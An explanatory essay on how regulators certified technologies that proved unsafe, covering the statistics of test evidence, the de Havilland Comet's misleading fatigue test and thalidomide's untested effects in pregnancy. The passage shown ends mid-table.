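# Technologies wrongly certified safe, and the institutional causes of false assurance

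## What a safety certificate claims and how it can be wrong

Safety certification is a formal decision, by a regulator or a body acting for it, that a product meets a stated safety standard. Many countries require this decision before airlines may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, and they require similar approvals for medicines, medical devices and nuclear reactors. Regulators have sometimes approved products that turned out to be dangerous. The best-documented cases include the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, which broke up in flight twice in 1954, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019.

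False assurance is confidence in safety that the evidence behind it does not justify. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe safety activities that reassure people without giving them grounds for confidence. They call this "probative blindness" and find it in daily safety work as well as in the history of accidents. Because the definition depends on evidence, assurance can be false even when the product is harmless. Jackson, in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, gives the example of a file from an unknown website, which nobody should call safe just because it happens to carry no virus.

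### Who makes the claim and who checks it

Aviation has unusually explicit rules about what a safety certificate claims. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers every aircraft of the same design. The applicant must show that the design meets all applicable requirements by submitting the design, test reports and computations, which the FAA examines before making its own finding. If a design misses a requirement, the agency can still approve it if other factors provide an equivalent level of safety. The agency must also find, in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. It is hard to establish by inspection that a design has no unsafe features.

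The maker supplies much of the evidence, and the regulator judges it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for airliner makers, accepts three kinds of evidence that equipment works properly: tests, analysis, and comparable service experience on other aircraft. In a test, engineers run all or part of the product and record what happens. In an analysis, they list the ways a system can fail, called failure modes, and work out the consequences and likelihood of each. Service experience is the record of what has happened to similar products in use. Each kind of evidence depends on an assumption that it does not itself establish. Test conditions have to resemble real use, the list of failure modes has to be complete, and the old product has to resemble the new one in whatever respects turn out to matter.

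### Accepted risks and false certificates

An accident does not by itself prove a certificate false, because regulators do not demand zero risk. The FAA ranks failures by severity and sets a permitted frequency for each rank. A "hazardous" failure, one that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, is allowed about once in ten million flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, is allowed about once in a billion.

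A safety certificate is false when the product does not meet the standard that the regulator found it to meet. A failure alone does not make it false. Suppose engineers estimate that an aircraft will have one hazardous failure per ten million flight hours, and the regulator accepts that risk. If the fleet has one such failure in ten million hours, the certificate was right. If it has five, the more likely explanation is that the estimate was wrong, because at the estimated rate, five or more failures would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand.

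A single incident can involve both a badly managed known risk and false assurance. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recounts how an air traffic control centre near Los Angeles lost voice contact with its aircraft on 14 September 2004, after a countdown timer in the software reached zero and shut the system down. The FAA knew of the bug and was already distributing a correction. In the meantime it had ordered a restart every 30 days, which the centre did not carry out. Aircraft violated the minimum separation distance at least five times, and on-board collision-detection equipment prevented anything worse. The bug was a known risk, badly managed. But the centre's backup system also failed within a minute of its activation, and confidence in that system looks much more like false assurance.

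### What a passed test is worth

Suppose an inspector has 200 new products, 100 safe and 100 unsafe, and can't tell which are which. Safe products pass the inspector's test 99% of the time. If unsafe products pass 90% of the time, 99 safe and 90 unsafe products will pass, so a product that passes has a 99 in 189 chance of being safe, or about 52%. The chance was 50% before the test, so the test is almost worthless. If unsafe products pass only 5% of the time, 99 safe and 5 unsafe products will pass, and the chance that a passing product is safe rises to 99 in 104, or about 95%.

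The maker can report a pass in both cases, but the two tests differ in how likely they are to pass an unsafe product. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds of safety by the pass rate for safe products divided by the pass rate for unsafe ones. This ratio is 1.1 for the weak test and 19.8 for the strong one. Passing ten weak tests that err independently raises confidence in the product's safety from 50% to only about 72%. If unsafe products all pass for the same reason, such as the test never reaching the conditions in which they fail, ten passes raise confidence no more than one does.

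Testers cannot directly measure how often an unsafe product would pass a test. To estimate this, they have to imagine how the product might be unsafe and ask whether the test would expose it. Engineers can sometimes make a test more revealing by making it harsher, since a beam that holds twice its working load will almost surely hold the working load. That inference assumes that the beam responds smoothly to stress. It doesn't carry over to software because, as Jackson notes, a correct answer to one input implies nothing about the answer to a similar one.

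### The rule of three

Rare failures are also hard to rule out, even when the test would catch every failure that occurred. Suppose that each trial of a product fails independently with the same small probability p. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. This chance is 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a rate below about 1 in 100. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, which agrees with Jackson's figure of roughly 5,000.

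By this rule, showing that a system meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous running. Even a fleet of ten thousand aircraft of one unchanged design, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century.

According to the FAA, the target comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. The figure therefore applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The target is not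 excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about one chance in ten of suffering such a failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see it fail once. The wait was about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows testing more than ten copies.

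Finding and fixing faults during testing is not enough to show that a product is safe. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so each further repair takes longer to reach and improves the product less. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so part of the earlier clean record no longer applies. Faster computers have since helped by letting engineers simulate enormous numbers of tests. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they observed that the doubt then moves to whether the simulated set-up and the check on its answers are trustworthy.

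### Why the rest has to be argument

According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an observer who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run as long again. To give even odds of another billion hours without failure, the observer must already have watched a billion. Most of the confidence in a very safe system therefore comes from sources other than the test. Someone who claims a typical life of a million hours after a thousand-hour test, for example, must have more or less believed that figure before the test began.

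A maker's track record can support confidence in a new product, but high confidence requires a long record. If a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, and one had no prior view of the method, the expected chance of success in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short, even on the generous assumption that the projects were alike.

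It can come from redundancy, the use of several components so that one may fail without harm. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each answer. If each program errs once in a million runs, and they err independently, a system running once a second has about one chance in 100 million of failing in an hour. Engineers used the same kind of multiplication in their risk estimates for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle. Without independence, the chance of failure for the three programs could be anything up to about one in a hundred, and testing cannot easily determine the true figure. In another of their examples, the programs fail together hundreds of times more often than independence implies, yet a century of testing would most likely pass without a joint failure. The available evidence counts against independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson,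 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, produced far more coincident errors than independence predicts. Engineers call an event a common cause when it defeats several safeguards that they had assumed would fail independently.

Mathematical proof has a different weakness, which is that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Jackson gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. To stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, the designers had the software disable it unless the wheels were turning. This requirement equated turning wheels with being on the ground. On a wet runway the aircraft aquaplaned, so its wheels did not turn, and it ran off the end with reverse thrust disabled. The software met its requirement, so neither testing it against that requirement nor proving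 that it met it would have exposed the fault.

The FAA itself warns that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough by itself, and it generally does not allow designs in which a single failure, however improbable, could cause a catastrophe. Because exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, it accepts evidence of a disciplined development process instead. It also considers the probability of crew error too uncertain to calculate. If the warning signs are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the maker may assume in its analysis that the pilots will respond correctly.

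Specialists disagree about whether this is good enough. Littlewood and Strigini objected that because nobody had found a way to demonstrate the reliability required of aviation software, the standard allowed certification on other, weaker grounds. By 2011 some engineers were using the pair's own argument to defend the standard, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, it must be correct to certify without doing so. Littlewood and Strigini answered that when the evidence is insufficient, the decision is a social and political one about acceptable risk, and officials should present it that way. The FAA points out that the safety achieved in service has remained acceptable. That is real evidence, though it is stronger for designs similar to their predecessors than for novel ones.

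One response is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers have recently begun to use them too. Jackson proposes a similar document for software, which would list every unproved assumption and who is responsible for it, so that an outsider can check the whole argument. The assumptions can still be false, but writing them down lets other people question them.

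### Three questions for every case

The evidence behind a safety certificate covers a failure mode only if someone looked for it. If no test or analysis could have revealed the failure mode, passed tests and clean reports are almost no evidence against it, however many there are. Checking whether anyone looked also distinguishes cases where people searched for the failure mode and missed it from cases where nobody searched.

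A single failure can be a warning that outweighs a long clean record, particularly when the record is still too short to support the safety claim. A warning also helps show whether the risk was known. If a maker or regulator saw the failure mode and carried on, the next question is whether they recorded and accepted the risk or explained it away.

Tests alone cannot establish very high levels of safety, so a certificate must also rest on premises that were not tested. The company that needs the certificate often chooses those premises, which gives it a reason to overlook errors in them. The regulator may have its own reasons to overlook them, such as a shortage of staff or an earlier approval to defend.

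## The Comet airliner and the fatigue test that misled its makers

The de Havilland Comet entered service with the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, killing 56 people. De Havilland had tested the cabin to higher pressures than any country's rules required. But its main evidence that the cabin would last came from a test section that differed from the aircraft in service in a way that made the section last longer.

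### Metal fatigue and pressurised cabins

To fly economically on jet engines, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day. The air there is too thin for passengers, so the aircraft kept its cabin at the pressure of air at about 8,000 feet. The pressure inside exceeded the pressure outside by up to 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), a difference about 50% greater than in other airliners. To save weight, de Havilland made most of the cabin's aluminium skin only 0.7 millimetres thick. The skin stretched slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent.

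Metal that easily carries a load once can break if the load comes and goes thousands of times. Engineers call this fatigue. Small cracks form and lengthen with each cycle until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load. The higher the stress, or force per unit area, the fewer cycles the metal lasts. Even among parts built to the same drawing, the longest-lived can last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived at high stress, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

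By 1951, engineers had studied fatigue for about a century. Gusts had broken the wings of several transport aircraft earlier than expected, and makers had begun to test wings under repeated loads. Cabins seemed less at risk because a cabin goes through one pressure cycle per flight, while a wing meets many gusts.

### What the rules required in 1952

The British government had delegated the technical side of certification to the Air Registration Board, whose council included aircraft makers, airlines and insurers. The Board's rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, and twice its working pressure without breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested it to double the working pressure.

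The company and the Board both believed that a cabin which survived double pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. They used strength under one large load to predict endurance under thousands of smaller ones. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, British rules already required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote". But until mid-1952 nobody saw a need for a separate fatigue test of the cabin.

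De Havilland calculated that the stress near the corners of the windows averaged about 28,000 psi over two or three inches of skin, less than half the 65,000 psi needed to break the alloy. The company did not think it could calculate the peak stress reliably, and preferred to rely on tests.

### The test, step by step

De Havilland built two test sections of the cabin, 26 and 24 feet long, and closed their open ends with stiff bulkheads. During the design work, its engineers pressurized the front section about 30 times to levels between the working pressure and twice that, and another 2,000 times to slightly above the working pressure. They meant these tests to check the cabin's strength, not its fatigue life.

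Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, then encountered the question of cabin fatigue on a committee for military transports. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed a new test of 15,000 cycles at one and a quarter times the working pressure. The extra quarter allowed for variation between cabins.

In July 1953, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, de Havilland began its own fatigue test. It reused the front section that it had already loaded to twice the working pressure, and cycled it at the working pressure rather than a quarter above. By September the section had withstood 18,000 cycles. The skin then failed from fatigue at the corner of a window. Since the Comet was meant to last about 10,000 flights, the company took the result as proof that it was safe by an ample margin.

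Even with a new section, testing one specimen could not have shown how much fatigue life varied between cabins. If the strongest cabins lasted nine times as long as the weakest, and the specimen was among the strongest, the weakest would fail after about 2,000 flights. De Havilland had some reason to expect less variation, because it believed the stress was low.

### Why the overload made the section last longer

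Investigators later estimated the stress at the edge of a Comet window at about 43,000 psi under working pressure. Doubling the pressure should have doubled this to 86,000 psi, well above the breaking stress, yet the test section had survived. It survived because the alloy is ductile, meaning it stretches permanently before it breaks.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the alloy starts to stretch permanently at 50,000 psi and never carries more than that. At double pressure, the metal at the window's edge stretches and its stress stays at 50,000 psi. The skin around it is under less stress and doesn't stretch permanently, so when the pressure comes off, it returns to its original size and squeezes the stretched metal. The stress at the edge drops by the full 86,000 psi, from 50,000 psi of tension to 36,000 psi of compression. The next ordinary flight adds 43,000 psi, which leaves only 7,000 psi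 of tension. Fatigue cracks grow mainly when tension pulls them open, so the overload greatly slows their growth.

Production Comets never went above one and a third times the working pressure. By the same calculation, that milder overload still leaves about 36,000 psi of tension at the window's edge on every flight. Real metal doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the inquiry's technical assessors had no doubt that the test section's heavier overload explained at least part of its long life. They also noted that the bulkheads might have altered the stress around the nearby windows.

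A second weakness of the double-pressure test was that a cabin would pass whether the stress at its window corners was low or dangerously high, because highly stressed metal there would stretch instead of breaking. Passing was therefore weak evidence about the peak stress, but De Havilland still cited the result as a reason to doubt the investigators' estimate of 43,000 psi.

### Flights resume with the cause unknown

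On 10 January 1954 Comet G-ALYP broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC suspended its Comet services the next day. A committee of BOAC, de Havilland and Air Registration Board staff then listed every cause it could think of, including fire, engine failure, faulty controls and fatigue in the wings. It considered fire the most likely. De Havilland's designers did not suspect fatigue in the cabin, because they thought the 18,000 test cycles had ruled it out.

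De Havilland and BOAC modified the aircraft to address each suspected cause. Lord Brabazon, the Air Registration Board's chairman, wrote that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Minister of Transport also consulted the Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body. It acknowledged that nobody had found the cause, and that the same fault might have destroyed a Comet in a storm near Calcutta in 1953, but it saw no justification for special restrictions. Brabazon was also a member of the Air Safety Board, so the Minister did not have two fully independent opinions.

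Passenger flights resumed on 23 March, before the navy had raised the front of G-ALYP's cabin from the sea. On 8 April a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples at about the same height and time after take-off as G-ALYP, killing all 21 people on board. It had passed a pressure test at one and a third times the working pressure in February. BOAC stopped flying Comets at once, and on 12 April the government announced that it had withdrawn the Comet's certificate.

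Fixing every suspected cause could make the Comet safe only if the real cause was among them. The fatigue test had led the Comet's makers to rule out fatigue, the real cause, and nobody reconsidered it after an aircraft broke up for no known reason.

There was probably time to test a Comet cabin for fatigue during the roughly ten-week suspension of flights after the Elba accident. After the second accident, the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's research centre at Farnborough, decided on 18 April to test a whole cabin. It had failed by 24 June, about ten weeks later, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. However, the RAE had far more resources for this investigation than anyone had committed after the first accident.

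### The water tank at Farnborough

The RAE tested G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. Engineers submerged the cabin in a tank, filled the cabin with water and pumped in more to raise the pressure. They used water because it hardly compresses, whereas a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. For each simulated flight, they raised and released the pressure once and bent the wings to imitate gusts.

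After another 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split from the corner of an escape-hatch window. It failed during a periodic check at higher pressure, but the inquiry judged that a few more ordinary cycles would have caused much the same failure.

| Cabin | Highest pressure applied, as a multiple of working pressure | Flights or cycles before failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2 | 18,000 |
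| G-ALYU, in the tank | 1⅓ | 3,060 |
| G-ALYP, near Elba | 1⅓ | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 1⅓ | 900 |

The tank test may also have overstated G-ALYU's fatigue life, since it did not reproduce engine vibration or the loads of take-off and landing. The RAE's head of structures suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service. In a later test of another Comet, G-ALYR, engineers applied cabin pressure without the wing loads. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports that this cabin lasted about twice as long as G-ALYU's.

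Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced that fatigue explained the accidents. If a typical cabin lasted 3,000 flights, he thought it unlikely that two would fail after only about 1,000. The RAE replied that the three cabins' lives differed by little more than three to one, well within the normal range. Evidence for the RAE's view came in August, when the search recovered a piece of G-ALYP's roof with signs of fatigue where the cabin had first split. The Naples wreck lay too deep to raise, so the inquiry could say only that fatigue was a possible cause of that crash.

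### The "square windows" story

The Comet's windows were rectangles with rounded corners, although the crashes are popularly blamed on square windows. On G-ALYR, the corners of the passenger windows had a radius of three inches. Time magazine published an early version of the popular explanation when it reported that later Comets would have oval windows instead of rectangular ones to correct the faulty design.

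G-ALYP split at one of two roof openings for radio direction-finding aerials, so this break was not at a passenger window either. The Science Museum holds the piece as *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*. The crack probably started at a bolt hole near the corner of the opening. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) explains that De Havilland had cut a conical recess there for the bolt's head, which left a knife-edge in the skin. In *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, Withey (2019) examined a replica of the broken surface and identified a probable manufacturing crack about 1.5 millimetres long at the hole.

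The later tests also point to the fastener holes. All sixteen fatigue cracks in G-ALYR began at rivet holes, even though the stress was higher at the window edges. None appeared at the aerial openings in more than 11,000 cycles, so a flaw in G-ALYP's roof may well have contributed to its failure. The Comet 2 had rounded windows, and its cracks also began at rivet holes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*.

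The story is still partly right, because the general level of stress at the corners of the openings was two to three times that elsewhere in the fuselage, and rounder openings would have reduced it. The inquiry itself concluded that the stress around all the openings was too high for a skin that would inevitably contain small flaws.

### Did the makers follow the best knowledge of their day?

Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, blamed nobody. He found that de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice and, given what they knew, had reasonably relied on the 1953 test. He also cleared those who had allowed flights to resume, because neither Britain nor other countries normally grounded a whole aircraft type after one unexplained accident.

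This defence is strong for the original certificate. De Havilland had done more than the rules required, and the regulator shared its mistaken belief about fatigue. Other makers worked the same way. Wanhill and colleagues recount that the US Air Force accepted Boeing's B-47 bomber after testing it only under steady loads, then lost four to fatigue in early 1958.

Withey argues that the science of the early 1950s could not account for the combined effect of high stress and manufacturing flaws. Using a crack-growth law from 1963, Withey calculated that G-ALYP would last 1,272 flights, close to the 1,290 it flew. The close match is partly luck, because crack growth in this calculation rises with the fifth power of stress, so a 5% error in the stress changes the predicted life by a fifth or more.

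The defence is weaker for the 1953 test. Harper told the inquiry that he had known an earlier overload might prolong the test section's life, but had thought the margin large enough to cover it. The margin could have covered either the effect of the overload or the normal variation between cabins, but not both. The cabin tested in the tank, which had not had such an overload, lasted about a sixth as long as the test section, which would still have allowed some 3,000 flights. Normal variation cut that to about a third, the 900 flights that G-ALYY made.

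De Havilland could have avoided this mistake without a theory of crack growth, by testing a new section or by attaching strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, at the window corners. Harper could not have known how large the overload's effect was, but he knew that the section might not represent the aircraft. The case for relying on the test became even weaker after a cabin with far fewer cycles than the test section broke up near Elba.

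The inquiry recommended wider use of strain gauges and thought that makers would probably have to test two complete cabins, one under steady loads and one under repeated loads. Hansard (1955) records that the government accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations. According to the FAA, British rules from July 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been strength-tested. Airliner makers also began to design structures that could survive a crack long enough for inspectors to find it. A crack in the Comet's skin was hard to find in time because, according to Atkinson and colleagues, about 90% of the cabin's life had gone by the time the crack was a quarter of an inch long.

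## Thalidomide and the tests never run on pregnant animals

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957 under the name Contergan. Thousands of women who took it in early pregnancy had children with missing or shortened limbs before the company withdrew it in November 1961. Grünenthal had never tested whether the drug harmed unborn children, whereas De Havilland had at least tested an unrepresentative Comet cabin for fatigue.

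In Britain, thalidomide was sold without independent certification because no independent body had to approve new medicines. The assurance that it was safe came from the companies selling it. The United States did require approval, and a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withheld it.

### What Grünenthal tested

Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* (2002) describes the animal results that Grünenthal's researchers published in 1956. Unlike other sedatives, thalidomide made mice less active without exciting them first. The mice could also still cling to a slowly rotating rod. The researchers also looked for a lethal dose. Toxicologists usually compare drugs by the dose that kills half of a group of animals. That dose was 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for one existing sedative and 600 for another. Mice that swallowed more than 5,000 milligrams of thalidomide per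 kilogram survived. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate smaller doses for 30 days.

The researchers knew that thalidomide barely dissolves in water, but they denied that this fully explained why the animals survived, and took their survival as a sign of "extremely low toxicity". They never measured how much of the drug reached the animals' blood. According to Botting, such measurements would have shown that the animals survived because they absorbed so little. A mouse that does not absorb a drug will survive whether or not the drug is poisonous, so its survival is almost no evidence of safety. Raising the dose does not make the test harsher if the extra drug also passes through unabsorbed.

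In 1960 George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, the company that sold thalidomide in Britain, warned that poor absorption might explain the drug's apparent lack of toxicity and that he had no suitable method for checking. Some months later he gave mice a finely ground form of the drug in sugar solution and found it highly toxic. Grünenthal had just started selling a preparation of this kind as a sedative for children.

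The evidence from patients was also weak. A doctor named Jung gave thalidomide to 300 people, with no placebo group, and did not report how long they took it. Jung checked the blood of only 20 patients, over four weeks, and published no figures.

### What "safe" covered

Grünenthal's researchers recommended thalidomide as a sedative that people could not use to kill themselves, which was attractive because the usual sleeping pills of the time were dangerous in overdose. According to the Wellcome Collection, the drug's sellers presented it as non-addictive and impossible to overdose on, and also promoted it for morning sickness, anxiety and insomnia in early pregnancy. Distillers claimed in an advertisement that pregnant women and nursing mothers could take it with complete safety.

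Testing whether mice survive one huge dose gives little information about what small doses do to an embryo. According to the Society of Toxicology's *The Tragedy of Birth Defects* (2018), as little as 50 milligrams of thalidomide taken between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation can cause defects in up to half of pregnancies. For a woman weighing 60 kilograms, that is less than one milligram per kilogram, or about one six-thousandth of the dose the mice survived.

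Nobody gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal before patients took it. Its suppliers later argued that companies did not normally run such tests at the time. Botting answers with the example of meprobamate, another sedative. In tests published in 1954, researchers fed it to rats for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined their young. This one example shows that Grünenthal could have run such tests, though not that they were normal.

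### Nerve damage, limb defects and withdrawal

The first known victim was born in December 1956, before Contergan went on sale. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had received samples for his wife. Nobody linked her condition to the drug at the time.

The first public warnings were about nerve damage. From April 1959 doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. In October a neurologist named Voss wrote to the company about three patients with nerve damage, and it replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". Grünenthal later tried to persuade another neurologist to withdraw or delay a paper on 20 more cases. By the end of May 1961 at least 1,300 cases were known, and the company had to accept that German pharmacies would sell Contergan only on prescription.

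Meanwhile, doctors were seeing babies with a very rare deformity in which the hands or feet grow close to the trunk. Two German doctors presented a pair of cases at a conference in September 1960, and by early 1961 there was clearly an epidemic. That August, the paediatrician H. Weicker found that five of 20 mothers had mentioned Contergan. He dismissed the connection because he had been led to believe that Americans also used the drug widely, and almost no such babies were appearing in the United States. The only American centre that reported cases to him was in Cincinnati, where the company testing thalidomide in the United States was based.

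In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar deformities within five weeks. He found that thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had taken, and persuaded his hospital to stop using it in June 1961. He also asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor thought the evidence was too weak to justify the cost.

The Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz made the connection in November, after visiting affected families. He wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November, and McBride's suspicions reached Distillers in London five days later. Both companies withdrew the drug that month. Grünenthal may have had earlier warnings. Coopes (2012) reported an allegation, in court papers from an Australian lawsuit, that doctors had told the company about deformities from 1959.

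Most estimates put the number of children born with defects at about 10,000, but nobody knows the true figure. In Hamburg, Lenz and Knapp's *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (1962) found the characteristic malformations in 0.17% of newborns. Such counts leave out miscarriages, and some mothers never knew that a remedy they had taken contained thalidomide. The definition of a victim has also changed. Pulse Uganda's *The Unseen Survivors of Thalidomide Want to Be Heard*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that settlements in 2014 raised the number of recognised survivors in Australia and New Zealand from 45 to about 150.

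### Frances Kelsey's review

The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide on 12 September 1960. US law required evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the drug was approved automatically, so a drug could reach the market through an oversight. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that the FDA had only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drug applications.

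The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency in August. In an interview published by the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors had thought a sleeping pill would be easy for a beginner. But she and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found faults in the application. Her fellow pharmacologist raised the same doubt about absorption as Somers. According to Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*, Kelsey was puzzled that the drug did not put animals to sleep. She also found that most of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were testimonials rather than scientific studies.

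Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that Kelsey could not reject the drug outright without proof that it was unsafe. She could, however, prevent automatic approval by declaring the application incomplete and listing what was missing. She did this when the first 60 days ran out, and the FDA kept finding gaps in Merrell's later submissions.

In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about four patients with nerve damage. Merrell's application had not mentioned this side effect, although the drug had carried a warning about it in Britain since September 1960. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, travelled to Europe to investigate. When he returned and suggested that poor diet might be partly to blame, Kelsey asked for documentation.

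The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. A drug that could injure adults within a few months might also harm a fetus, which could be exposed for up to nine months and cannot break down drugs as an adult can. FDA doctors already had reason to worry, because hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It offered to add a warning to the label but would not run a longer study. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes a memo of 26 September 1961, two months before the news from Germany, in which Kelsey recorded her concern about a possible effect on the fetus.

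Murray argued that so many people had used the drug that any problem in pregnancy would already be known. Wide use is good evidence of safety only if someone would notice any harm and trace it to the product. European doctors had noticed the deformities, but most had not yet connected them with thalidomide.

Kelsey did not foresee missing limbs, and described her objections as largely theoretical. Since Merrell was willing to print warnings, the FDA might eventually have approved the drug if the news of birth defects in Europe had come later. But her demands for evidence kept it off the American market for 14 months, until that news arrived.

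### The Americans who took it anyway

Companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing. Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. No earlier experimental drug in the United States had gone to more than 200 doctors or 5,000 patients, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*.

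Merrell's marketing department ran part of this programme, and salesmen told doctors they need not keep track of who took the tablets. A trial without such records exposes patients to a drug's risks but produces almost no evidence about them. The FDA knew of only 30 or 40 of the doctors involved until April 1962, when Merrell supplied the full list. The agency eventually linked 17 affected births to thalidomide, though about half of the mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Because records were poor, there were probably other cases.

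The scandal revived a stalled reform bill, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed unanimously in October 1962. The law and the regulations that followed required companies to show the FDA their animal evidence before testing a drug on people, report alarming side effects immediately, and prove that their drugs worked. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent. These changes dealt more directly with Merrell's careless trial than with Grünenthal's failure to test thalidomide on pregnant animals. The FDA laid the basis for standard birth-defect tests in 1966, according to Kim and Scialli's *Thalidomide* (2011).

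### Would animal tests have caught the harm?

Botting argues that more extensive animal testing would have prevented the disaster. The best evidence comes from Somers, who gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits only after the warnings of November 1961. By April 1962 he had reported young with shortened front legs. He used 150 milligrams per kilogram, far above a human dose, but the peak level in the rabbits' blood was only about three times that in patients. He later got the same result with 30 milligrams per kilogram. A competent test on rabbits would therefore very probably have revealed the danger.

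A test on pregnant rats or mice might not have revealed that thalidomide harms embryos. The Society of Toxicology notes that mice are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits and non-human primates are. Kim and Scialli describe an experiment that exposed embryos in culture to about twice the peak level of thalidomide found in patients. Rabbit embryos lost half of their glutathione, a substance that protects cells from damage, while rat embryos did not. This points to a biological difference between the species.

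Botting puts more weight on bad experiments, though he was defending animal research against campaigners who blamed it for the disaster. Laboratory animals often eat deformed young, so researchers must remove the fetuses before birth. Skeletal defects in rats are hard to see without a dye, and in one study using the dye doubled the number found. Thalidomide also breaks down in alkaline solution, so some researchers may have tested only its inactive remains. Botting reasons that when results conflict, the negative ones are probably wrong. But a company whose only study was a negative one in rats would have had no positive result to compare it with.

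Rats did react to thalidomide, mostly by losing embryos. In the two years after the withdrawal, about 20 papers reported smaller litters and signs that embryos had died in the womb. A researcher who counted dead embryos would probably have noticed the harm, but one who examined only the newborn rats, as in the meprobamate study, might have seen just small litters of normal pups.

### Testing in two species

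Theunissen and colleagues (2016) compared studies of 379 drugs in rats and rabbits to find out how often the results differed. They counted any harm to the embryo or fetus, from slow growth to death.

| | Harm in rabbits | No harm in rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in rats | 164 drugs | 68 drugs |
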